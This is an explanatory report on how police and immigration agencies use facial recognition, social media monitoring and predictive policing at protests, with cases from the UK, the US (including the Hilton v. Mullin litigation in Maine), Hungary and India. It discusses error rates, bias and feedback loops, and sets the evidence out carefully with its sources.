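Suppose 100,000 marchers all walk past the cameras and the system has a hit rate of 50 percent. A study of Essex deployments published in March 2026 found that the system correctly identified about half of the people on a watchlist, according to the Guardian. The London log lists eight false alerts among the 1.94 million faces from January to April, a rate of about 0.0004 percent. The two rates come from different police forces, but they are of the right order of magnitude.

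The number of wanted people in the crowd is the hardest figure to estimate. At King's Cross the software raised three correct alerts. If it caught half of the listed people who passed, there were about six among 13,111, or roughly 50 in a crowd of 100,000. Three alerts are a weak basis for that estimate, so the table also includes a lower one of five wanted people.

If 50 of the 100,000 marchers are wanted, the software finds 25 of them. The other 99,950 marchers produce 0.4 false alerts on average, so 98 percent of alerts are correct (25 / 25.4). The last two rows show a change of threshold, with hit rates and false alert rates invented to show the direction of the effect.

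| Case | Wanted people | Hit rate | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 50 | 50% | 0.0004% | 25 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Fewer wanted people | 5 | 50% | 0.0004% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 86% |
| Lower threshold | 50 | 80% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 30% | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.1 | 99% |

The lower threshold finds 15 more wanted people, but it also flags about 100 marchers who are not on the list. Almost no one in the crowd is wanted, so even a false alert rate of one in a thousand produces more false alerts than correct ones. Officers compare the pictures before they stop anyone, which would catch some of the false alerts, but they would have to make 140 comparisons in a crowd that may not welcome them.

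If police keep the threshold high, they will miss some wanted people, and at the published rates they would miss half of those in a march. The share missed at a real protest may be higher, because hats, flags, scarves and tightly packed heads make faces harder to capture. Police cannot calculate the hit rate from ordinary deployment logs, because they do not know how many wanted people passed without an alert. To measure it, they have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the cameras.

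A correct alert does not always call for an arrest. In Victoria, Reuters saw officers stop a man, question him briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant. About half of the London alerts from January to April led to an arrest.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

False alerts in London are rare, but they have disproportionately affected Black people. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten. The number is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if half the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about once in 18 tries.

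The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, or the watchlist may contribute. A false alert requires a similar-looking person on the list, so a list with many Black faces gives a Black passer-by more chances of a mistaken match. Location adds to this. The London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, found that more than half of deployments in one recent year were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the London average, according to the Guardian.

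In the Essex study, the system very rarely flagged the wrong person, but it was more likely to recognize men than women, and significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than people from other groups. It made fewer errors with Black people, which also means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white person who walks past the same van.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the 22 Essex deployments, which ID Tech Wire summarized in July, found no false positives among 353,000 faces at a threshold of 55 on that system's own scale. This is reassuring about the overall false-positive rate, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 118,000.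 With no false positives, the evaluation also cannot show whether that rate differs between ethnic groups, and it does not address the gap in hit rates.

A single accuracy figure is not enough for police. They need the false alert rate and the hit rate for each demographic group, at the threshold they use. A force that lowers its threshold for a protest to miss fewer wanted people cannot rely on a bias test done at a higher threshold.

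### Searching the footage afterwards

Retrospective facial recognition is better suited than live cameras to investigating violence at a demonstration, because police already have footage of the offense and need to identify the suspect. Retrospective searches also involve only the faces that investigators choose, although the footage includes the surrounding crowd.

The English riots of August 2024 are the main example. Police had arrested 1,280 people within about a month, most of them after facial recognition searches of video, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt details police use of facial recognition during anti-immigration protests*. The share that depended on facial recognition is uncertain. Police had footage from body cameras, security cameras, doorbells, drones and social media, and they can also identify people in it without software, for example when an officer recognizes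 a face or a member of the public supplies a name. A count of arrests that followed the use of video does not separate these identifications from facial recognition matches.

The Metropolitan Police described the software more cautiously at the time. Deputy Assistant Commissioner Andy Valentine said it would "help officers identify those behind criminal disorder," according to Biometric Update's *Met Police increase use of facial recognition amid UK anti-immigration riots*. The riots also led the government to promise more live facial recognition cameras, though most of the arrests came from recorded footage.

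Eight months after the September 2025 march, more than 50 suspects were still unidentified, although the force had footage and access to the search software. The database consists mainly of arrest photos, so a search may never identify a first-time offender, however good the software is.

Investigators also look for people suspected of offences other than violence, and may find them after a protest ends. Two days after the May 2026 protests, police arrested a 28-year-old man in Plymouth, more than 200 miles from London, on suspicion of stirring up racial hatred. A picture online showed him at the pro-Palestinian march with a sign that called for people to be hanged. Officers had failed to find him in the crowd, but a specialist team identified him later, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Further arrest following Saturday protests*. The force did not explain how the team did this.

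French police were accessing footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to Crow's Nest, which linked to an article on their use of facial recognition and social media images. That figure does not measure how many rioters they found, so it cannot show whether the method worked. French law lets specially authorized officers search the national criminal records database, TAJ, during an investigation but not during an identity check in the street. The investigative outlet Disclose found police running these searches during street checks anyway, with phones and software from the German company Cognitec, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. US immigration agents do something similar with their Mobile Fortify app.

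Retrospective searches also carry a greater risk of wrongful arrest. The Metropolitan Police has said that no one has ever been arrested because of a false live alert, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in 2025. That record covers only live cameras in London. After a live alert, an officer can look at the person's face, ask for a name and check documents. After a search of footage, the officer has a blurred still and a list of similar faces, and the suspect may live in another city. If the right person is not in the database, the top match is the stranger who looks most similar.

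Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a young British-Asian man, in January 2026 because of one such facial recognition error, according to The Canary, a British news site. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and British police do not publish a count of wrong arrests from retrospective searches to compare with the figures for live facial recognition.

In its December 2025 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, the Information Commissioner's Office said it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm that police forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing not to have been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, but acknowledged that measures to address the bias were under way.

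### Deterrence

Zero arrests at a march do not prove that facial recognition failed, because wanted people may have stayed away to avoid being recognized. Such deterrence would explain the zero alerts at the British Grand Prix, but a crowd that never contained many wanted people would explain them equally well.

The main evidence for a wider effect comes from the Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Police made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). Offenses classed as violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. The claim of one false alert in almost half a million faces is consistent with the log for the 12 town center operations from January to March. That log lists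 one false alert, on January 9.

The fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras. A comparison with the previous year cannot separate their effect from that of the extra officers nearby or other changes in Croydon. Arresting 173 wanted people could also reduce crime without deterring anyone. The same difficulty applies to the police claim, reported by Biometric Update, that facial recognition contributed to a drop in London's murder rate.

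The log allows a rough check of one part of the deterrence argument, that wanted people learn to avoid the cameras. In January 2026 the software raised 6.6 alerts for every 10,000 faces in Croydon town center. In five operations there between September 9 and October 15, after close to a year of regular scanning, it raised 6.4. Some wanted people may not have known about the cameras, and others may have stopped coming while newly wanted people took their place, but there is no sign of the steep decline that strong deterrence should produce.

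A march is different because police announce the cameras in advance and the news spreads. On May 13, Harman named the borough where the cameras would be three days later. A wanted man who heard this could stay home, or he could take a train to a different station and join the march from there.

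## Are lawful protesters and observers being identified?

Lawful protesters and observers are being identified in the United States. Since 2025, federal immigration agents have photographed the faces and license plates of people who film them, and in several cases agents soon showed that they knew where those people lived. Most of these people were observers, who watch or record agents at work without taking part. A license plate is enough to find a name and address, so agents who know someone's identity have not necessarily used face recognition.

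New York police ran an early face search of a protester in 2020. They accused Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organizer, of assault for shouting through a bullhorn near an officer's ear at a June march. In August dozens of officers surrounded his Manhattan apartment for hours. Journalists photographed one officer holding a printout from the department's Facial Identification Section, with a picture that seemed to come from Ingram's Instagram account. The department confirmed that it had used facial recognition.

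The police could call the face search for Ingram an ordinary search for a suspect. A rule limiting such searches to people suspected of violence would not have protected him, because the complaint about the bullhorn was enough to make him a suspect.

In September 2025, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said that filming ICE officers and posting the footage online "is doxing our agents," according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). Doxing usually means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. In a December memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi listed doxing law enforcement as domestic terrorism. An agent who accepts both statements could treat a person who posts a video of an arrest as a terrorism suspect.

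### What agents can learn from a face or a plate

ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025. It compares an agent's photo of a face with about 200 million images in several government databases, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). If the app finds a likely match, it displays a name and biographical details. The photo and the location where the agent took it then go into the Automated Targeting System, which the government uses to screen travelers.

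Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that represents observers in Maine. The figure does not show how many of those uses involved observers or protesters. In September 2025 ICE also paid $3.8 million for tools from Clearview AI, which has copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites and can match someone whose only available pictures are online.

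Since November 2025, ICE agents have been able to scan license plates with a phone app called Mobile Companion. The app shows where cameras have previously recorded the car and its travel patterns. It also draws on commercial data brokers for phone numbers, home addresses, associates, social media activity and voter registration. Agents can put a plate on a watchlist and receive an alert whenever a camera in a national network records it.

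A plate lookup identifies the owner of the car, who may not be the person at the scene. It works even if the person is wearing a mask.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand police agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. Some local police already had access in June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). Local officers police most American demonstrations, so the plan could bring the app to marches unrelated to immigration.

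### Observers in Minneapolis

Thousands of ICE and CBP agents went to Minnesota in the winter of 2025–26 for Operation Metro Surge, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion article critical of the campaign, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote that Mobile Fortify played an integral role.

In January a DHS official asked agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on "agitators, protestors, etc.," according to the Protect Democracy complaint. Agents were to enter the information on a form titled "intel collection non-arrests." The title suggests the form was for people the agents had not arrested, so the request reached well beyond people suspected of violence.

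Michael Khalili spent months driving behind ICE vehicles to document what officers did. Officers photographed him and his car and told him to stop, according to NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). A day after one of these encounters in March, he lost his membership in Global Entry, which speeds approved travelers through US border control. The government restored it after a HuffPost journalist asked about the case.

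Khalili said a state trooper threatened him in May with a harassment charge for following ICE. In June, federal prosecutors secured indictments of 15 Minnesota activists for conspiracy to impede or injure an officer. One count concerned a defendant who had followed ICE vehicles across state lines on the same day the trooper warned Khalili. Khalili's wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children, and he stopped following ICE.

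The timing suggests that someone linked the roadside encounter to Khalili's travel file, but it does not prove this or show whether an agent ran a search on his face or license plate.

The prosecution of the 15 activists has also revealed older surveillance methods. A court filing in August contained more than 200 pages of undercover agents' notes and photos, including dozens of pictures of cars, according to News From The States' *New court filings reveal more details of undercover agents' surveillance* (2026). The agents had targeted groups and events as well as individuals.

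On September 10 Khalili and Common Cause, a nonprofit that promotes participation in politics, sued DHS, the FBI and other agencies, seeking a nationwide court order to stop the agencies from threatening observers or punishing them for watching. DHS told NPR that ICE respects the right to observe but "will take necessary steps" if observers interfere with its operations. The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as interference. Several Minnesota observers had followed vehicles, which is easier to describe as interference than standing in a parking lot with a phone.

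### Hilton v. Mullin: three days in January

The Maine case is the best documented, because the observers made videos and their lawyers later questioned officials under oath. DHS began Operation Catch of the Day on January 20, 2026, and said it had a list of 1,400 people to arrest.

That morning Polyxenia Pantos pulled over on the way to work and photographed a group of agents for about five minutes. Pantos stayed at least ten feet away and did not speak to them, according to the amended complaint. The car belonged to Pantos's spouse, Carlyn Williams. At 3:17 p.m., Williams received a call from someone who claimed to be from DHS and asked whether anyone else drove her car. The caller told her to discourage Pantos from doing such things, because people who did might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

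The next day Elinor Hilton filmed an arrest in a Home Depot parking lot in South Portland. One agent held his phone about six inches from her face. Another told her that if she kept "coming to things like this" she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist and agents would come to her house that night. Agents ordered her not to come closer, and she complied.

On January 23, Colleen Fagan was filming agents from several car lengths away when one filmed her face and another appeared to record her license plate. When she asked why, the second agent said, "Cause we have a nice little database," and told her she was now "considered a domestic terrorist."

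Hilton and Fagan gave sworn accounts, and the judge wrote that the videos confirmed what happened to them. He was less sure what the agents did with the pictures afterwards.

Three residents of nearby Westbrook said agents led them to their own homes after the residents followed or filmed them. These accounts appear in the complaint as allegations. In a friend's recording of one encounter, an agent tells Liz McLellan, "This is a warning. We know you live right here." The recording shows that agents knew her address, but not how they got it. ICE later used a picture of McLellan filming agents in a press release about its arrests. The release is no longer on ICE's website.

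### The denials and the March ruling

DHS denied having a database of domestic terrorists like the one the agents had mentioned. Hilton and Fagan sued on February 23 and asked for an emergency order to stop agents from collecting their data and threatening them. The lawsuit is now called Hilton v. Mullin, after Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin.

The government replied with sworn declarations from two supervisors, who said that ICE and its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), had searched their databases, found no entry for either woman and were not investigating them. The government called the agents' remarks "empty threats" that violated DHS policy. That policy prohibits targeting people for exercising their First Amendment rights and generally bars keeping records of how citizens exercise those rights, except for authorized law enforcement. Hilton and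 Fagan answered that the supervisors had searched only some databases, and that collecting the data was itself unlawful.

At a hearing on March 16, the women's lawyers conceded that they did not know whether the agents had used government or personal phones. They also did not know whether anyone had run the pictures through Mobile Fortify or Mobile Companion. Some of the pictures were still on agents' phones, partly because of a duty to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

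Judge John Woodcock refused the emergency order on March 23. He found no evidence that a database of observers existed, although he noted that the government had carefully avoided denying it outright. It had said only that Hilton and Fagan were not in one. He also found that two sworn accounts did not establish a general practice. In a similar case in Los Angeles, a court had relied on statements from nearly 50 journalists, legal observers and protesters.

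Woodcock also found too little evidence that the women would face such threats again, because supervisors had reminded agents of the policy. He considered the proposed order too vague to enforce, partly because agents would have had to recognize the two women in order to leave them alone. He wrote that he was not condoning the agents' conduct and that later evidence might show a wider policy.

Some of that evidence emerged on the afternoon of the March 16 hearing, when CBP officers at the Jackman border crossing held Pantos and Williams for about an hour as they returned from an anniversary trip to Quebec. The couple were in Pantos's car and say they had not mentioned owning another, but an officer asked about Williams's car and its license plate, according to the amended complaint. They joined the lawsuit in April.

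### What the October motion adds

ICE's denials became narrower in June. The agency still said it had no protester database, but its recently departed head had told Congress in a letter that it collects data on people it suspects of potentially unlawful activity (Joffe-Block 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). Those people could include protesters.

The court allowed the plaintiffs to question officials and obtain documents on a limited scale, covering agents from two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on October 2, uses the results. The motion presents one side's case, but it quotes sworn testimony and internal messages.

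The plaintiffs say the person who phoned Williams was an agent, J.C., who also classified her in an investigative database. They attribute the border stop to that record. They say J.C. also tried and failed to create a similar record for Hilton, and labeled other observers at her encounter for being "professional protestors." The public copy of the motion omits the labels.

This is compatible with the government's sworn statement that its searches had found no entry for Hilton or Fagan, but it is much harder to reconcile with the description of the threats as empty. If the plaintiffs are right, an agent who warned of a watchlist also created a record that border officers could see. Wired called the system "a Palantir-built database" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database* (2026).

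In March the government told the court that threatening to designate someone a domestic terrorist violated its policy. A witness whom DHS chose to testify on its behalf later said under oath that such threats could be an appropriate technique.

**Leading observers home.** When a team reported what it was doing with some observers, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home." The same DHS witness testified that agents who lead observers to their houses are acting "within their scope and they can do it." The plaintiffs say that in June an agent led Hilton to the address on her driver's license and stopped conspicuously in front of the house.

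Some of the testimony supports the government. At a briefing before the operation, an official told agents to let people exercise their First Amendment rights, and an email instructed them to give anyone who interfered one warning and then make an arrest. The plaintiffs argue that the whole record shows an officially approved practice of intimidation, and that no agent was disciplined. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the excerpts, and the judge has not yet decided whether they prove a policy or the conduct of a few teams.

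In February the women asked the court to stop the government from collecting their data. The October motion is narrower and would still allow agents to photograph observers. If granted, it would require that Williams's records be archived, bar adverse action against the plaintiffs based on information that agents collected because of their protected activity, and forbid the watchlist threats and the drives to observers' homes.

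The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Much of that filing, and of the evidence behind the October motion, is sealed or redacted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). The Press Herald asked the court on October 23 to open the records. As of November 23, the list of filings in Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) showed no ruling on the October motion.

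### Proven and inferred face scans

The Maine videos show agents filming observers' faces at close range, but they do not prove that software searched those faces, because a phone recording video looks the same as one running Mobile Fortify. The best evidence of identification there is the call to Williams, which suggests that the identification came from the license plate. The caller reached the car's owner and had to ask who else drove it, which would have been unnecessary if a search of Pantos's face had succeeded.

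One account from Minnesota comes closer to proof. Nicole Cleland, an observer from a Minneapolis suburb, said in a sworn court declaration that an agent addressed her by name in January 2026 and told her that agents had facial recognition. She lost her Global Entry membership three days later. Even if her account is accurate, the agent could have identified her from her license plate and mentioned facial recognition to frighten her.

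According to the Protect Democracy complaint, three current and former DHS officials anonymously told the New York Times that agents were using facial recognition and similar technologies to track protesters, separately from immigration investigations. Two ICE officials, also anonymous, told Reuters about an internal database of protesters' names, photos, locations and license plates. Together with the Minnesota request for pictures of people not under arrest, these accounts make it likely that agents have used facial recognition on some lawful protesters, but they don't show how many.

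The complaint also describes leaked entries from a DHS intelligence database that record people's protest activity, such as using a bullhorn, without alleging any crime. DHS analysts had found those people through open sources, so the entries are evidence that DHS identified protesters, but not that it scanned their faces.

### Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, banned assemblies that violate a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to minors. The 2025 law let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Because attendance itself was the offense, police could identify marchers without suspecting them of violence or even of blocking traffic.

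Police banned Budapest Pride, and Mayor Gergely Karácsony declared it a city event that needed no police permission. On June 28, 2025, between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched, far more than in earlier years, past cameras that had recently appeared on lampposts along the route. In July the police announced they would not take action against people who had attended, but prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026.

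The police could identify the mayor without software. The cameras on the route do not prove that anyone searched the marchers' faces, and the decision not to fine the marchers removed the main official reason to run such searches. Their numbers may have protected them, since fining 100,000 people would have been expensive and unpopular. A small Pride march in a provincial town would not have that protection.

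### India

Indian officials have been much more open about using facial recognition. In February 2020, clashes over a new citizenship law turned into riots in Delhi that killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament in March that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people, and a day later he raised the figure to over 1,900. He said police had loaded voter identity cards and driver's licenses into the system. A year later Delhi's police commissioner gave a much smaller number. He said facial recognition had matched 137 suspects with police records, out of about 1,800 arrests.

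Those searches concerned a deadly riot, but police had already used the technology to monitor peaceful political activity. The Indian Express reported in December 2019 that Delhi police had used their software to extract faces from footage of past protests and screen people entering a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Police wanted to keep out people who might shout slogans or raise banners. They had acquired the software the year before, after a court case about finding missing children.

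Farmers who opposed new agricultural laws camped outside Delhi for more than a year from November 2020. On January 26, 2021, some of them left the agreed route of a tractor parade, fought with police and entered the Red Fort, a historic monument. Police said they were using facial recognition on video of the violence to look for suspects, but the footage also included thousands of other farmers.

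When farmers marched again in February 2024, police in the state of Haryana said they would seek to cancel the passports and visas of people whom cameras and drones had recorded breaking barricades. They did not say whether they had identified those people with facial recognition software.

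## Monitoring posts and forecasting unrest

An analyst with monitoring software can begin with a post written hundreds of miles away, a week before a march, whereas an agent who photographs an observer has to stand nearby. Forecasting software estimates where trouble will occur, sometimes before anyone has announced anything. American police have used monitoring software on protests for more than ten years, but the evidence that any police force uses software to forecast protests is much weaker.

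### What a monitoring contract buys

ICE has a five-year, $5.7 million contract for the social media monitoring platform Zignal Labs through the reseller Carahsoft. The contract became public in September 2025, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*. Zignal advertises in a pamphlet that its platform analyzes more than eight billion posts a day and gives clients "curated detection feeds." The Pentagon and the Israeli military also use the platform.

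ICE pays about $1.1 million a year for software that gives it access to posts others have already collected. Suppliers of such software buy data feeds from the platforms, copy public pages, or buy posts from data brokers. Agency staff don't have to follow an account to read its posts, so the owner has no sign that they are reading them.

The posts are of little use until software sorts them. Keyword searches do this badly, because a search for "ICE", the US immigration agency, also returns posts about hockey and cold drinks. Users can instead give a language model a plain-language instruction, such as "find posts that call on people to gather outside a detention center this week." The model labels each post and can extract the date and place. It handles slang, but it can mislabel a joke, a quotation or a news report as a threat.

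If a model wrongly flagged one post in 100,000, scanning eight billion posts a day would produce 80,000 false flags daily. Customers therefore filter the posts first, and their choice of filter determines whose speech analysts read. An analyst who searches for a protest movement's slogan will mostly get lawful speech.

Alert software compares the current number of posts about a place or topic with the usual number. If posts that mention a certain courthouse average 40 an hour and rarely exceed 60, a jump to 200 causes the software to notify the customer and show the most widely shared posts. This is a good way to notice a crowd that is already forming. But it measures how much attention an event is getting, so a vigil and a riot can look alike until someone reads the posts.

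*Mission Creep* (Hubbard, 2026), an article for the advocacy group American Immigration Council, reports that in Minnesota, ICE bought social media monitoring and location-tracking systems that their makers market for use at protests. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, writes that ICE uses the company Penlink to collect data on social media users. Both accounts are critical of the agency, and they are better evidence of its capabilities than of how it has used them, since ICE has not specified whom it targets with these systems.

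Many accounts do not carry a real name, so an agency needs the platform's help to identify the people behind them. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report, ICE paid contractors millions of dollars to identify accounts that posed threats to the agency, then subpoenaed social media companies for the users' names. Reddit objected that its users were engaged in protected speech. Prosecutors had brought no charges in these cases.

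### From Geofeedia to the fusion centers

Geofeedia, an American company, let police draw a shape on a map and read social media posts sent from inside it. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published records about the company's work with police. Geofeedia had told one department that it had more than 500 law enforcement and public safety clients, and its sales material listed unions and activist groups among "overt threats."

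The company also wrote that after Freddie Gray died in April 2015 of injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody, its clients in the county police ran photos from social media through facial recognition software, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them directly from the crowd. This was a boast to customers, so it is weak evidence of how well the tool worked, but it shows what Geofeedia thought police wanted. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access to their data after the disclosure.

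Other suppliers continued to pass posts to police. In 2020 the journalist Sam Biddle reported that Dataminr, which alerts customers to breaking events, had sent police posts about the George Floyd protests, including posts about peaceful gatherings.

Much of this information now passes through fusion centers. According to Biometric Update's *Surveillance shadows No Kings protests*, analysts in DHS's intelligence office have monitored posts, hashtags and livestreams about protest movements and sent summaries to police through these centers. On October 18, 2025, about seven million people joined the No Kings rallies against President Trump. Analysts at the Central California Intelligence Center had listed rallies in Sacramento, Fresno and Stockton in a bulletin. The analysts acknowledged that organizers had billed the events as nonviolent, but wrote that they were preparing "additional intelligence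 products." DHS says it collects only publicly available information.

A July 2026 bulletin from the Orange County Intelligence Assessment Center in California shows in more detail what such analysts look for. It concerns city council meetings about Flock, a company whose cameras read license plates for police. *Cops Warned to Look for 'Suspicious Behavior' From People Opposing Flock* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the bulletin at length. The analysts had found "no specific and credible threats" and no public information that extremists were involved, but they warned that extremists might see the meetings as "a desirable target."

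They encouraged police to look for "suspicious activity," such as "excessive clothing," unattended bags and "unusual questions or behavior." Their list of possible public safety risks included a turnout too large for the room, the presence of journalists and people sharing video of the meeting online. They also noted that the Los Angeles Police Department had just ended its contract with Flock, which could draw more people and pressure other councils to do the same.

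Some of this is ordinary planning, since a city needs to know whether 30 people or 500 will come, and shouting can stop a council from working. Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) reports that the center's analysts ended their warning by stating that they report on protected activity only for operational planning, to keep demonstrators and the public safe. That purpose does not explain why they raised extremism after finding no sign of it. Unusual questions are also weak evidence of danger at a meeting held so that residents can ask questions.

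Koebler does not describe any meeting where police acted on the warning, and AI does not appear in the extracts. An analyst could have written the bulletin after reading the local news and a few public posts. Better software would let that analyst write a bulletin for every council meeting in the state.

Police who do not watch public posts can miss danger. After the English riots of August 2024, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces had not predicted the rising disorder well enough. False claims about the Southport killer had spread online before crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. In July 2025 the government said it would create a national team to gather intelligence from the internet. The inspectors' criticism supports searching posts for calls to violence, a much narrower task than recording who opposes a camera contract.

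Software that reads public posts also misses private chats. During the Minnesota immigration operation, undercover agents joined groups on the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a New York Times report. DHS also used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, to obtain more than three years of financial records from an environmental group and a labor union. Neither organization had been charged.

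### The unions' lawsuit

The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and DHS in New York on October 16, 2025, over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. The unions' members include many foreign graduate students and researchers. In EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the online speech of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country for views it dislikes, then threatens them with immigration enforcement. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, wrote that noncitizens have to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status.

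Some of the monitoring is official policy. Since June 2025 the State Department has told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, and it later extended the checks to skilled workers. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for work permits, asylum and citizenship, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in fiscal year 2025. The unions say the surveillance also covers visa holders and permanent residents who have not applied for anything.

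The government asked the judge to dismiss the case in March 2026. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026) argued that the unions had combined separate policies, press reports and a few arrests into a single program that does not exist. It said that different agencies use different technologies for different purposes. It also said that the unions had not identified anyone who lost an immigration benefit because of the checks, and that agents had not used surveillance technology to find the three permanent residents whose cases the complaint describes. Finally, it argued that immigration law sends challenges to deportation through the immigration courts.

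The unions also argued that the monitoring chills speech, relying partly on surveys in which members reported changing what they post. In May, Clayton and Jude (2026), in *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, answered that fear of a program is not enough to sue unless a member can show a specific harm. They relied on *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that people could not sue merely because they knew the Army was collecting information on civilian political activity. The rule makes secret monitoring hard to challenge, because people rarely learn that an agency has read their posts.

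The government has defended the policy more directly in public. State Department spokesman Tommy Pigott said noncitizens "do not have the same First Amendment rights as American citizens," according to LegalReader.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied the motion to dismiss on October 1, 2026 (EFF, 2026). The ruling lets the case go forward but does not decide whether the program exists as the unions describe it. The role of AI is the least certain part. When the unions sued, The Intercept (2025) described the exact tools as "shrouded in mystery." In a separate lawsuit by university professors, an immigration official testified in July 2025 that many of the names his team investigated came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists critics of Israel. The best-documented cases of the government pursuing noncitizens for their views therefore did not depend on AI.

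### Two districts with equal crime

Predictive policing software has a different weakness, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol A more, so their records show 60 offenses there and 40 in B. The force has ten patrols, and each finds five offenses a month in either district.

If the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and find 30 offenses, while four go to B and find 20. After a year the records show 420 offenses in A and 280 in B. A still has 60 percent of the total, so the new data seem to confirm the old error. If the software instead sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, A ends the year with 660 offenses and B with 40.

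Reports from the public weaken the effect, because victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The last column of the table adds 25 such reports a month in each district.

| How the software assigns patrols | A's share of records after a year, patrol finds only | A's share with public reports added |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60% | 53% |
| All to the top-ranked district | 94% | 74% |

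The true share is 50 percent in every case. An analyst could discover this by dividing the offenses found by the number of patrols sent, which gives five per patrol in both districts, but software that uses only the totals would miss it.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the problem with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, then the best-known American product, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. National survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but the algorithm sent police mainly to poorer, largely nonwhite neighborhoods where officers had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added extra recorded crime in the places the algorithm chose, it assigned those places even higher risk.

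The company could reply that it did not forecast drug crime because drug records depend on where officers look. Burglary records come mostly from victims. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that a system learning only from what patrols discover can keep sending officers to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public reduced the effect but did not remove it. They proposed discarding some of the offenses that officers find in places where the system often sends them.

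Protest records could produce the same loop. A force that sends many officers to one movement's marches will make more arrests there than at marches with few officers, even if the marchers behave alike. A program that ranked future marches by past arrests would then recommend more officers for that movement's marches.

### Field trials

PredPol's strongest results came from a Los Angeles trial run by George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom were connected with the company. Each day, either the algorithm or a crime analyst picked the patrol areas. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), they reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, and that patrols following it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent.

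RAND, a research institute, found no such benefit in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2012 some police districts used a statistical model to predict where property crime would occur, while comparison districts used ordinary maps of past crime. Priscillia Hunt and colleagues reported in 2014 that property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with the model. The trial covered few districts, and not all commanders followed the plan, so it could have missed a modest effect.

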